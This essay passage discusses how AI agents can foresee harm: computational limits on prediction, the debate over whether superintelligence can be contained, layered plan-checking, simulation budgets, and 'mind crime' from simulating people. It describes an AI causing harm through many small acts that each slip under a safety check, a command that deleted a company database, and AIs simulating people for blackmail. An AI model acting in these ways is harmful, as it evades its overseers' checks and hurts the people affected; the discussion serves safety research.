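A budget a hundred times larger would add two steps to the first row and one to the second. Real agents face these limits whenever they plan, often with far smaller budgets, because a detailed simulator may run only a few steps a second.

### Processes with no shortcut

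The time a clock's pendulum takes to swing a million times can be calculated without simulating each swing. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, suggested that such shortcuts are the exception. A process is *computationally irreducible* if no method can find its outcome with much less computation than the process itself performs. Wolfram argued that a shortcut requires a more sophisticated computation than the one the process performs. But a computer is also a physical system, and its behavior can be determined only by running it. A physical system that can act as a general-purpose computer therefore has no general shortcut.

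This problem differs from chaos because, as Wolfram explains in *A New Kind of Science*, fully knowing the starting state and the rules does not reduce the work needed to predict an irreducible process.

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Some soon produce a blank row or regular stripes, but others produce patterns that look random. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, and so is irreducible. Wolfram conjectures that almost every process that isn't obviously simple is irreducible too.

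In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram trained a neural network on 32 million examples of one automaton's behaviour. The network predicted the simple stretches correctly but the complicated ones only roughly. It had just 800,000 parameters, so the result is weak evidence about larger networks. An AI that knows the automaton's rule can also run it instead of predicting the outcome.

Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps, but a fast computer can complete those steps before the real process does. An agent can therefore often find out what a script will do to a database by running it on a copy. Simulating ahead is harder for physical processes with an enormous number of parts. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, which contains more than 10^25 molecules, each following a path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions.

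Still, we can know whether the office is warm without those paths. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) tested how widely this idea applies. They grouped the cells of each automaton into blocks, described each block in less detail, and looked for a rule for the blocks that always agreed with the original. They found one for 240 of the 256 automata.

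Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row into blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow a simple rule, in which a block stays black only if both its neighbours are black. Every black stretch therefore loses one block at each end per step, and a stretch of 100 blocks disappears after 50 steps. No simulation is needed to work this out, though the block rule doesn't determine where single black cells will appear.

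For the 16 other automata, including the random-looking rule 30, they found no block rule and don't know whether none exists or they lacked the computing power to find one. Their longer study, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argues that the chance of finding one approaches certainty as the blocks get larger. But a block rule may not predict what we need to know. The simplest one they found for rule 110 shows only that the pattern white-black-white-black-white never appears after the first row.

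It therefore matters to an agent whether the harm it wants to avoid depends on fine detail. For example, a few large-scale quantities determine where a falling refrigerator lands, but whether someone is standing there may depend on a phone call that made them stop for a moment.

### Plans that no program can judge

Some questions about the future have no general solution, however long the computer runs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself stop, then does the opposite. Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem extends this result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

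Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied the halting problem to harm in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. For any program *T*, they construct a larger program that first runs *T* in isolation and then does something that harms people. The larger program is harmful only if *T* stops, so a checker that could recognise every harmful program could also determine whether any program stops, which is impossible. To extend this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can run any program and that it takes the state of the world as its input. They accept that in practice a checker might have a very small, but never zero, error rate.

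In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) objects that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers check particular ones. Similarly, no method can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected such restrictions, arguing that problems such as epidemics and climate change are too complex for a restricted AI. CSER replies that these problems aren't arbitrary either, and that a capable system would choose routines likely to finish and to help.

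CSER has the stronger case when an agent is checking its own plans, because the agent decides which plans to consider. It can discard any plan that it fails to prove harmless in the time available. If its model and its definition of harm are right, it will never approve a harmful plan. Rice's theorem allows this because the agent will also reject some harmless plans. Limiting how far ahead the agent checks also helps. No method can always tell whether a program will ever do harm, but the agent can find out whether it does harm in its first million steps by simulating them.

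Some permanent guarantees are also easy to check. Rule 110 can run any computation, so many questions about its long-term behaviour are undecidable. But anyone can confirm that the pattern white-black-white-black-white never appears after the first row. Five cells depend on only seven cells in the row before, so checking 2^7 = 128 cases is enough.

The impossibility proof therefore places little practical limit on an agent that can choose simpler plans. Defining harm is a bigger obstacle, which the proof avoids by assuming that the AI's programming language has an explicit command for harming people. CSER also concedes that a program can be predictable in principle but too complicated for anyone to predict in practice.

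### A predictor inside its own world

A simulator has to fit inside the world it simulates. If a world consists of 100 switches and 60 of them are the agent's memory, the memory can represent at most 2^60 states, but the world has 2^100. The agent could copy the 40 switches outside its memory and have 20 to spare, but it has no room for a full copy of itself as well. More memory wouldn't help, because it would add to the world that the agent has to copy.

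This rarely matters for an agent that leaves out most of the world's detail, but it matters more when the world contains other simulators. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which the inhabitants of an accurate simulation build their own simulations, whose inhabitants build more, and so on. An agent that deals with people who use AI to plan has a milder version of this problem, since predicting those people exactly would require computing what their AI computes.

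An agent may also be unable to predict an event that depends on its own prediction. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves that for every predicting device there is a yes-or-no question that it can't be sure of answering correctly. Suppose a computer will display an answer at noon, in a universe where each state has exactly one past and one future. The states in which it displays "yes" at noon lead to a particular group of states at one o'clock. The computer must answer whether the universe will be outside this group at one o'clock. Either answer will be wrong, because the universe will be inside the group if the computer displays "yes" and outside it if the computer displays "no".

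More computing time makes no difference, and neither does giving the computer the right answer in advance. The argument doesn't depend on chaos or quantum physics, and it would apply even to a machine more powerful than any ordinary computer.

Wolpert's later *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) proves that two devices can't both reliably predict each other if any setting of one can occur together with any setting of the other. Suppose one AI has to say whether a second will answer "yes", while the second has to say whether the first will answer "no". The first is right only if both give the same answer, but then the second is wrong. For example, if both say "yes", the second has wrongly predicted that the first would say "no", so at least one of them must fail in every case, however intelligent they are.

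Wolpert points out that these limits are often irrelevant, because people want answers to particular questions, and for any one question, some device could answer it. The path of a refrigerator doesn't depend on what anyone predicts about it, but a public traffic forecast can change the traffic. If a forecast of a jam keeps drivers off a bridge and a forecast of a clear road attracts them, either forecast will be wrong. A numerical forecast can still be right. Suppose that when the agent announces that a share *x* of drivers will take the bridge, a share 0.9 − 0.5*x* actually does. If it announces 60%, 60% will take the bridge. This works when drivers respond gradually to the forecast, but if they all change their minds at the same threshold, every figure the agent could announce may be wrong.

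## How detailed and how long a simulation should be

An agent that can't compute every future has to choose which ones to compute, how far to follow them and in how much detail. Computation takes time and money, and the delay can do harm. An agent should therefore simulate only when the result could improve its decision enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

### What a simulation is worth

Suppose a plan has a 99% chance of gaining 5 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Its expected total is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5.05, so an agent that knows nothing more declines and gets 0. If the outcome depends on facts the agent has but hasn't worked through, such as the contents of a long script, a perfect simulation would reveal the outcome in advance. The agent would go ahead only in the 99% of cases without a disaster, for an expected total of 4.95 instead of 0, so the simulation is worth 4.95.

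| Share of disasters the simulation misses | Expected total if the agent acts on every all-clear | What the simulation is worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| A tenth | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| A quarter | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Half | −0.05 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent should decline to act no matter what the simulation predicts, so the simulation can't change the decision and is worth nothing. False alarms matter much less in this example. A simulation that catches every disaster but wrongly predicts disaster in a fifth of safe cases is still worth 3.96.

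These figures don't account for the computing the simulation uses. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the full definition of the *value of computation*, crediting it to 1991 work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. This value is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs a computation and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved.

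The words "continues in the best way" matter because one run may be worthwhile only if others follow it. Suppose the agent has several simulators that each miss half of all disasters, independently of one another, and each run reduces the payoff by 0.2. One run is worth nothing, so an agent that considers only the next run never starts. But two runs together miss only a quarter of disasters and are worth 2.45 before the reduction. Five runs are best, with a net value of about 3.64. This works only if the simulators miss different disasters.

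In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) call an agent "myopic" if it considers only one more computation, and note that such an agent tends to stop too early. They prove that whenever a myopic agent would run another simulation, an ideal agent would too. They also prove that an ideal agent's average number of runs can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a run, which here is 4.95/0.2, or about 25.

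A single decision can take far longer than the average. Suppose one option succeeds half the time and the other succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. Simulated successes and failures of the second option can keep cancelling out, leaving the agent as unsure as it was at the start. If each run takes little enough time, simulating again is still the best choice each time. Even an ideal agent can therefore spend more time on a decision than the decision was worth.

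Hay and colleagues also show that the value of a simulation depends on the agent's other options. In their example, plan A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and plan B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability. If the agent also has a third option worth 0, a perfect simulation of B is useless because the agent would choose B whatever the result, while simulating A improves the decision by 0.25. If the third option is worth 1, simulating B gains 0.375, which makes it more useful than simulating A.

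Many game-playing programs choose what to simulate using rules designed for a gambler facing a row of slot machines, where every bad pull costs money. Hay and colleagues argue that these rules don't suit simulation, because simulating a bad move usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Programs that use the rules therefore simulate poor-looking options too little, and the rules don't specify when to stop and act. Methods based on the value of computation did better than the standard slot-machine rule in single choices and in the game of Go. For an agent that must avoid harm, a large part of the case for simulation is that it can study a dangerous plan as closely as a safe one without hurting anyone, at least if the people in the simulation are modeled too crudely to be harmed themselves.

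### Deciding what to think about

Working out the exact value of every possible computation would defeat the purpose because, as Russell and Subramanian (1995) observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, choosing the best computations is often harder than the original decision. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved hardness results for three simple versions of the problem. Russell and Subramanian propose looking for the program that performs best overall on the available hardware, instead of optimising each decision separately. Such a program may use crude rules about when to think, as long as they work well across the situations it meets.

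Crude rules can be good enough. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used the myopic rule in a program for the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat a standard search program that judged positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions.

Callaway and colleagues had a program learn from practice a rule for deciding whether to keep computing. The benefit of further computation usually lies between the benefit of one more run and that of perfect information, and a program can estimate both quickly. Their program learned how to weigh these two estimates against the penalty for further computation. In one test, it decided how much evidence to gather before making a yes-or-no prediction. It scored at most 5.2% below the best possible rule and on average 20.3% above the myopic one. However, it learned by making thousands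 of these decisions, and an agent can't practise on real disasters that way.

### Checking plans in layers

*Creating Friendly AI* proposed a fixed rule for dividing up the effort, which Yudkowsky called layered mistake detection. As an algorithm, it runs roughly like this:

1. Invent plans with cheap local rules and past experience, and check them only for nearby problems.
2. When a plan is complete, test whether it could have large or irreversible effects. This "major-action check" relies on visible features of the act, such as the weight of an object or the amount of computer memory affected.
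3. If it could, simulate far ahead and look for disastrous consequences. Otherwise, skip this step.
4. Carry out the plan if no check has failed, or go back to step 1.

Looking far ahead for only a few plans can greatly reduce computing time. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and considers 100 plans for each. A local check takes a thousandth of a second, a major-action check takes a hundredth, and a long look ahead takes 100 seconds. Looking far ahead for every candidate would take 116 days of computing per day. Doing so only for the finished plan from each decision would take 28 hours, which is still more than a day. If the major-action check selects one finished plan in a hundred for a long look ahead, all three checks together take under 19 minutes.

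The value of computation explains why this division makes sense. Suppose that, on a single scale of harm, a spill counts as 1, an injury as 10,000, and the time and computation used by a long look ahead as 0.1. Suppose also that the long look ahead catches every disaster. For the refrigerator, it is worth running if the chance of injury is above 1 in 100,000. For the bottle of Coke, where the likely accident is a spill, the chance of a spill would have to be above 10%. The agent doesn't need precise probabilities to tell these cases apart.

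The major-action check has to be reliable, though, because an act that it wrongly passes is not simulated far ahead. The command that deleted PocketOS's database was a single call to a cloud provider, much like many harmless calls. A check based only on the size of the command would have passed it. To catch it, the check would have had to account for what the command could destroy.

Yudkowsky described the method as an interim solution. He warned that checking a finished plan only partly makes up for failing to think about a problem while forming the plan. A search that doesn't account for distant harm may keep producing harmful shortcuts, because these often appear to need little time and few resources. Each one is another chance for the final check to fail.

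The method can also fail through what Yudkowsky called "autonomic blindness", in which the agent does harm through many small acts, none of which triggers the major-action check. In his example, an AI wipes one bit throughout its memory through a million separate small decisions, each affecting a 64-kilobyte block. A check that would react to a gigabyte of changes isn't triggered because it is never applied to more than one block at a time. People are largely safe from this because they can't perform a thousand acts at once.

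Judging each act separately by the value of computation doesn't solve the problem either. If a check takes computation worth 0.1, it isn't worth running on a single act with an expected loss of 0.05. But a thousand such acts have a total expected loss of 50, and checking them together might take little more computation than checking one. The agent therefore has to consider how to group its acts before it decides which to check.

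Yudkowsky suggested several remedies. A separate process could look for unexpected patterns across small decisions, perhaps by sampling them at random. If 1% of a million decisions were part of the same harmful pattern, a sample of 500 would include at least one more than 99% of the time, though the process would still have to recognise it. The AI could also pass all its real-world acts through a single queue for inspection, which might slow it down badly. As a last resort, it could look far ahead for every decision, however trivial. He didn't expect the problem to arise in an AI capable of harming anyone, because he thought designers would solve it almost automatically, but he didn't rely on that.

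### How far ahead to look

A long rollout gives errors more time to grow, but a short one may end before anything important happens. In September 2026, Alrasheed and colleagues tested this trade-off on simulated robot arms and found that short rollouts were a serious limitation even when there were no errors.

Their planner simulated each candidate sequence of actions for five steps and preferred the one that came closest to a target, such as a picture of the finished task. They counted it as reliable for targets a given number of steps away if, on average, no more than 10 of 100 random sequences scored better than an expert's next five steps. It was reliable for targets up to five or ten steps away, depending on which of five networks interpreted the images. The expert took between 16 and 53 steps to complete the tasks.

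Making the prediction network 81 times larger improved its predictions but didn't extend the range. Training it on five-step rollouts instead of single steps extended the range from five steps to ten for one of the image networks, but training on longer rollouts gave no further benefit. Longer rollouts during planning did help. With a target 20 steps away, an average of 33% of random sequences beat the expert's with five-step rollouts, 16% with ten-step rollouts, and none with 20-step rollouts.

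The researchers then replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which predicted every outcome exactly. With five-step rollouts, the arm succeeded in 92% of episodes when its targets were five steps ahead, but in only 41% when they were 20 steps ahead. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40% at the longer distance, so better predictions would have made almost no difference there.

The problem was that the planner scored its rollouts by how close they came to the target. Closeness is a poor guide when the right first move is a detour, as when an arm has to move around an object before grasping it. When the target is distant, all the candidates may also end up about equally far from it. In a drawer-closing task, the five-step planner ranked the expert's actions below about three quarters of the random ones.

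In a further test, the planner attempted 16 tasks on its own, with 20 episodes of each. In the table, "feedback" means that the planner saw the real result after every step and planned again.

| Rollout length and target | Feedback | Computation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, picture of the finished task | No | Standard | 23% |
| 30 steps, picture of the finished task | No | Six times standard | 36% |
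| 5 steps, picture of the finished task | Yes | Standard | 30% |
| 30 steps, picture of the finished task | Yes | Standard | 47% |
| 30 steps, picture of the finished task | Yes | Six times standard | 52% |
| 5 steps, subgoals five steps ahead | Yes | Standard | 76% |

To stay within the standard budget, the 30-step planner considered 17 candidates at a time instead of 100. Simulating a few plans to the end worked better than simulating many only partway. The longer rollouts helped despite the errors that built up in them, which qualifies the usual advice to keep rollouts short.

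Nearby subgoals helped most, but they came from a demonstration of the same episode by an expert who had already solved the task. Finding such subgoals without help is still an open problem for an agent. The picture of the finished task also came from that episode. When it came from another episode, where the objects could be in different places, 30-step rollouts with six times the computation raised success only from 25% to 32%, and success fell on five of the 16 tasks.

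The study measured whether the arm finished its task, not whether it broke anything. Subgoals may be much less useful for avoiding harm, because a planner that looks five steps ahead to a subgoal misses a disaster at step 20. The planner could instead end each short rollout with an estimate of what would follow, as Dreamer 4 does in training. But an agent learns such an estimate from experience, so the estimate can leave out any disaster missing from that experience.

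### Which details to leave out

A simulation can support a good decision without resembling the world in every respect. Christopher Grimm and colleagues formalised this idea in 2020 as *value equivalence*. A model is value equivalent to the world if it leads to the same value estimates for a given set of policies and a given set of ways to value the resulting states. Alrasheed and colleagues describe such a model as preserving returns rather than futures. MuZero follows the same principle by predicting only the quantities it needs for planning.

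The building with 300 light switches has 2^300 possible states. If the agent's reward depends only on three switches that control an alarm, and the others don't affect them, a model with eight states is enough. It gives the right value for every policy and is small enough to search completely.

The small model is safe only as long as the reward includes everything that matters. Suppose one of the other 297 switches controls the power to a patient's ventilator, and nobody included the patient in the reward. The small model is still value equivalent for the original task, but it can't predict the harm. If someone later adds the patient to the reward, the agent needs a new model, whereas a model of all the switches could have predicted the new reward straight away.

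A value-equivalent model can also discard risks by averaging them. In the refrigerator example, a model that predicted a guaranteed total of −90 for the window would correctly rank it below the stairs. But a person could not use that model to find out how likely an injury was. The agent would also find no benefit in looking out of the window first, even though that is the best plan, because in this model every push ends the same way.

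Grimm and colleagues' definition accounts for this, since the averaged model is equivalent only for policies that don't look first. As the sets of policies and values grow, fewer models qualify, until only an exact model of the world is left. So before leaving anything out, a designer has to decide which choices and harms the agent might one day need to consider. A cautious designer could keep quantities that don't affect the present reward, such as people's positions, and accept a slower simulation.

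### What speed cost Dreamer 4

The developers of Dreamer 4 measured how much speed they lost by generating more detail. Their model generates each video frame by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in several passes of a neural network. More passes take longer but usually give a better picture. The table shows selected stages of the design, all running on one graphics processor. The quality score is Fréchet video distance, which compares statistical features of generated and real videos. Lower scores are better.

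| Version of the model | Frames per second | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| 64 passes per frame | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 passes, same training | 9.1 | 875 |
| 4 passes, trained to take large steps | 9.1 | 329 |
| The same, with a new prediction target and error weighting | 9.1 | 102 |
| The same, with more efficient training and network design | 28.9 | 91 |
| The same, with four times as much spatial detail | 21.4 | 57 |

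Cutting the number of passes made the model about 11 times faster but nearly tripled the quality score, where higher is worse. The new training method removed almost all of that loss without slowing the model down, by teaching the network to predict the result of two smaller steps in one large step. Comparing frames over time in only one layer out of four improved both speed and quality. These changes let Hafner and colleagues add more spatial detail while still exceeding the game's own 20 frames per second.

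How much fidelity is lost when a model is made faster therefore depends on how developers build and train it. At 0.8 frames per second, simulating the 20 minutes that an experienced player needs to find a diamond would take more than eight hours. The final version would take about 19 minutes. Each version trained for 48 hours, so some of the improvement in quality came from faster training.

An agent needs a simulation to get the results of its actions right, but a good quality score shows only that the videos look right. Hafner and colleagues tested this by having a person try 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside several models of Minecraft. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and none in Lucid-v1, which ran about twice as fast, at 44 frames per second. An agent using Lucid-v1 could have simulated about twice as many futures in the same time and learned very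 little about the game from them.

### Using cheap simulators to spare costly ones

An agent may have several simulators of the same process, some fast but rough and others accurate but slow. *Multi-fidelity* methods run the rough ones for most of the simulation and the accurate ones only where the extra accuracy matters.

The simplest method is screening. Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans, a rough simulator that takes ten seconds per plan, and a detailed one that takes an hour. Running the detailed simulator on every plan would take nearly six weeks. If the agent uses the rough one to pick the best 20 and the detailed one to check those, the job takes about 23 hours.

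Screening is fairly safe when the rough simulator can only reject plans. The agent loses a benefit if it wrongly rejects a good plan, but the detailed simulator can still catch a harmful plan that it wrongly accepts. Missed harms are more dangerous in Yudkowsky's layered method, because the low-compute check can approve an act by itself. Screening still tends to pass plans that the rough simulator overrates, and the detailed simulator won't remove them if it has the same flaw.

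Another method combines results from both simulators to estimate an average, such as the expected damage from a plan. The agent runs both on the same few scenarios and measures the average difference between their results. It then runs the rough simulator on many more scenarios and corrects the average result by that difference. If the detailed simulator is accurate, the corrected estimate is right on average even if the rough simulator is biased.

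For example, suppose a rough run takes 1 unit of computing time, a detailed run takes 100, and the agent has 10,000 units. Results from each simulator vary with a standard deviation of 10. With 100 detailed runs, the estimate has a typical error of 1. The agent could instead run both simulators on 70 scenarios and the rough one on 2,930 more. The typical error then falls to 0.42 if the two simulators' results have a correlation of 0.95, but rises to 1.2 if the correlation is only 0.5, which is worse than using the detailed simulator alone. The combination is also poor at finding rare disasters that only the detailed simulator can produce. If such a disaster occurs in 1 of every 1,000 scenarios, 70 detailed runs have a 93% chance of missing it.

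Timor and colleagues analysed a similar choice for training in imagination, where somebody has to score the imagined rollouts. With a fixed budget for scoring, a developer can buy many cheap, noisy scores or fewer accurate ones. The noise that reaches the policy's training is then limited by a bound proportional to

cost per rollout × variance of the noise at that cost,

so the developer should choose the option with the smallest product. If a quick score costs 1 and has a variance of 9, while a careful one costs 4 and has a variance of 1, the products are 9 and 4, and careful scoring is better. If careful scoring reduced the variance only to 4, its product would be 16, and the quick scores would win.

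The formula leaves out bias, which adding more scores can't remove. If quick scorers tend to overlook the same kind of injury, careful scoring is worth more than the formula suggests.

### Spending on states or rewards

An agent also has to pay for the data used to build its simulator. Some data record which state follows an action, and others record how good or bad the result was. Data on how good the result was can be much more expensive if they require an expert's judgement. Timor and colleagues derived the best split between the two kinds of data from their bound on how far a policy's value in the model can differ from its real value.

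They assume that each error shrinks as a power of the amount of data. With *N*_dyn examples of state changes, the error in predicted states is proportional to *N*_dyn^(−α), and with *N*_rew examples of rewards, the error in predicted rewards is proportional to *N*_rew^(−β). The best split is the one at which the last pound spent on either kind of data reduces the bound by the same amount. This gives

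*N*_dyn / *N*_rew = (α/β) × γ*R*/(1 − γ*K*) × (*c*_rew/*c*_dyn) × (ε_dyn/ε_rew).

Here *c*_dyn and *c*_rew are the costs of one example of each kind, and ε_dyn and ε_rew are the errors remaining at the best split. As in the bound, γ is the discount factor, *K* limits how fast small gaps between states can grow, and *R* limits how much the reward can change with distance.

In an artificial control task, Timor and colleagues measured α as 0.11 and β as 0.96, so ten times as much data cut the error in rewards by 89% but the error in states by only 22%. One likely reason is that a reward is a single number, while a state consists of many. Suppose that γ = 0.99, *R* = 1 and *K* = 0.9, that a reward example costs ten times as much as a state example, and that the two remaining errors are equal. Under the formula, the best ratio is then about ten state examples for every reward example. With a discount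 factor of 0.9, which gives later steps less weight, the best ratio is about five to one, because the later effects of state errors count for less.

The formula's exact numbers are not reliable. When Timor and colleagues applied it to a standard control problem using worst-case values of *K* and *R*, the recommended ratio was typically about 2,000 times too high. Using sensitivities measured in each case instead reduced the typical error to about 5% in their nonlinear test cases. But measuring them requires evaluating the policy in many slightly altered models, which may be impractical for a large system. A developer can still use the formula to decide which way to shift the balance, towards more reward data when scoring takes fewer resources or the horizon gets shorter, and towards more state data when small errors in the state grow quickly.

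## Simulating people: accuracy and moral cost

Most of the harm an agent can do depends on what people do. A falling refrigerator is dangerous because somebody may be walking past, and a warning sign prevents accidents only if people read it. An agent that wants to foresee harm therefore has to predict what people will do. Making a model more detailed usually takes only more data and computing time, but a detailed enough model of a person might itself be someone, and the simulation could hurt them.

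### When a model of a person is a person

Yudkowsky described this problem in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that lives among people will look for the model that best predicts what they do and say, including what they say about their own feelings.
2. The best models of complicated things often copy them part by part. Astronomers worked out that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, using models that followed the planets from moment to moment.
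3. The best model of a person may therefore be detailed enough to be a person, though not necessarily the same one. If someone asked a detailed model of Yudkowsky whether it was conscious, it would say yes for much the same reasons as he does.
4. An AI tries many models and discards those that predict badly. If the models are people, discarding them kills them, possibly by the trillion.
5. This could happen early. Nobody knows whether a human mind is the simplest kind that can have experiences, so a young AI might create such a person while trying to understand its programmers.

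Planning increases the number of simulated people. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, considers 100 plans for each, and runs 100 rollouts of each plan with five people in every rollout. It then simulates 50 million people a day. If each rollout covers an hour, those people live through about 5,700 years in total.

The AI can run this risk even when its question isn't about people. Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI that reads the instructions for a toaster oven and has to work out what their writer meant.

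Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) named the problem "mind crime". According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12*, Bostrom's example is an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. An AI might also simulate people for blackmail, or to make outsiders unsure whether they are in a simulation themselves. Bostrom classed mind crime as a "malignant" failure, alongside two others in which an AI ruins the real world while pursuing its goal. A summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies ranks it below those two. One member of the reading group doubted that it belonged with them, since humanity would survive it and it could happen more than once. Those are reasons for people to fear it less, but they don't reduce the harm to the simulated beings.

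*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively suggests that two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one, and that running it faster doesn't reduce the amount. If so, better hardware would let an agent do more harm in the same time. It adds that the law may have to restrict what an AI does in its private thoughts.

The LessWrong post *Computation Hazards* (2012) treats mind crime as one kind of computation hazard, which it defines as a large harm that may come merely from running a vast amount of computation. Some programs would be hazardous because they run nearly every possible algorithm. For example, Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning, tests every possible explanation of its data, and some of those explanations contain people. A commenter objected that no conceivable computer could get far enough for this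 to matter, and the author agreed that the case was mostly of philosophical interest.

The realistic danger comes from programs whose task leads them towards simulating people. In the post's example, someone asks a predictor what an engineer will do if he gets a contract, and the easiest way to answer may be to simulate the engineer's mind. Predictors may therefore pose this danger even though people often consider them safer than agents because they don't act.

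### What simulated accidents could cost

An agent that simulates in order to avoid harm looks for accidents on purpose. Suppose a plan would injure someone with probability *p*, and the agent runs *N* rollouts to find out. On average, the rollouts contain *N* × *p* injuries. Let *w* be how much a simulated injury matters compared with a real one, allowing for the chance that nobody is there to feel it. The simulation then does harm worth *N* × *p* × *w* injuries and prevents at most *p* real ones, so it does less harm than it prevents only if

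*N* × *w* < 1.

For 100 rollouts to do less expected harm than one real trial, a simulated injury has to matter less than 1% as much as a real one. With the 3 million rollouts needed to rule out a one-in-a-million risk, it has to matter less than one three-millionth as much. The agent can reduce the simulated harm per decision by stopping each rollout just before the injury or by using the same results for many decisions.

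Importance sampling makes disasters more common in the simulation, so the agent needs far fewer rollouts and less computation to reach the same accuracy. It still needs the same number of simulated disasters, about 160 in the earlier example with six safeguards. The agent therefore creates and deletes fewer people but injures just as many.

### A test that may answer "don't know"

Yudkowsky asked for a *nonperson predicate*, a test that returns 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for anything else. A program that gets a 0 is therefore not a person, but one that gets a 1 may or may not be. Arbital's *Mindcrime* calls these answers "Not a person" and "Don't know". An AI could have several such tests and run any program that gets a 0 from at least one. Yudkowsky hoped that simple tests would quickly clear most of the models an AI needs, so that only models of people would need more specific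 tests.

Such a test requires knowing only one thing that every person must have, not a full theory of consciousness. If every person needed a lasting memory, for example, any program without one would pass. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a similar idea from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, that designers eliminate the risk of artificial suffering if they can reliably leave out any one of the conditions suffering requires.

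But they have to be right about the condition. Yudkowsky suspected that in practice nobody could clear up half of the confusion about consciousness without clearing up the rest, and he offered only trivial tests. A test that returns "don't know" for every program is never wrong, but it is useless. A program that squares the numbers from 1 to 100 is obviously not a person, but it can't predict people. A useful test has to pass some programs that predict people well.

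Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a test, because the test may reject any number of harmless programs. The same reasoning applies to an agent checking its own plans. But we lack a definition of what to test for.

Arbital describes two further obstacles. First, no test can safely approve a whole class of programs if that class can carry out any computation. Even a model of gravity, with enough bodies in it, could encode a computer that encodes a person. Second, the AI keeps searching for accurate models. If the test blocks the most accurate model of a person, the next most accurate is also unusually likely to be conscious. The search therefore tends to find models that the test wrongly passes, much as planning tends to find plans that look good because of errors in the world model. If the AI tries ten million models that are people and the test wrongly passes one in a million of them, about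 ten get through.

The test also must not run the program it checks. As Bogdan Butnaru pointed out in a comment on Arbital's article, if we run a program and ask it whether it feels conscious, we have already done the harm by the time it answers. Analysing the program without running it could also take a computation complex enough to contain a person, perhaps one that the program itself would never have produced. Applying the test to itself first raises the same problem, because that check could contain a person too. The regress ends if the first test is simple enough for people to check by hand, such as a strict limit on memory. But a limit strict enough to be certain of excluding every person may also exclude every good model of a person.

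There is also no sharp line between running a program and analysing it. *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* considers a compiler that speeds up a simulated world by skipping its empty regions. The results stay the same, so a being in that world couldn't notice the difference. Nobody knows how much of the computation a program could skip before that being no longer existed.

### Why not let the AI work it out?

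In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson asked why the designers had to solve this problem themselves, when a Friendly AI is supposed to help with hard moral questions. There would be little point in building one if people had to answer them all first. Yudkowsky replied that to solve this problem without creating people, the AI would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious.

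Arbital gives the example of designers who ask the AI what people would conclude if they thought about personhood for a thousand years. The obvious way to find out is to simulate people doing that, so the designers would already need the answer to make the request safely.

This is a good argument against that particular request. Arbital also suggests that even abstract thought about consciousness might be unusually likely to create conscious beings, but gives little reason for this. A philosopher can think about consciousness without imagining a complete person, and an AI could presumably do so too. Yudkowsky also accepted in the comments that designers could in theory leave the question to the AI if they were sure it wouldn't create anyone while working on it. They could be somewhat surer of this if they didn't let the AI model individuals until a test exists. Arbital suggests a limited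 AI of this kind, which would represent other minds only with very simple models.

Arbital also suggests storing simulated people instead of deleting them, and making sure that they are happy or at least don't suffer. Storing them might prevent their deaths, but it would not undo an injury. An agent also can't keep all its simulated people happy if it is using them to learn how people behave in a fire.

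### Does accurate prediction need a mind?

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the claim that the most accurate model copies its subject part by part. This is true of planets but not of the weather models described earlier. Those models predicted large-scale weather better when they learned the average effect of small events without reproducing them. A model could likewise learn what a person tends to do without reproducing the thoughts behind it. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and asked how anyone could know that the remaining computation was not conscious. That is a fair reply to someone who claims to be certain it isn't, but it doesn't show that the danger is likely.

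The argument is stronger for a model that has to predict everything correctly. In a 2025 discussion of *Why white box redteaming makes me feel weird*, a commenter claimed that a language model that perfectly predicted all their writing, including new texts, would contain a simulated copy of them. By contrast, an agent deciding whether to push a refrigerator out of a window only has to predict where people will be standing.

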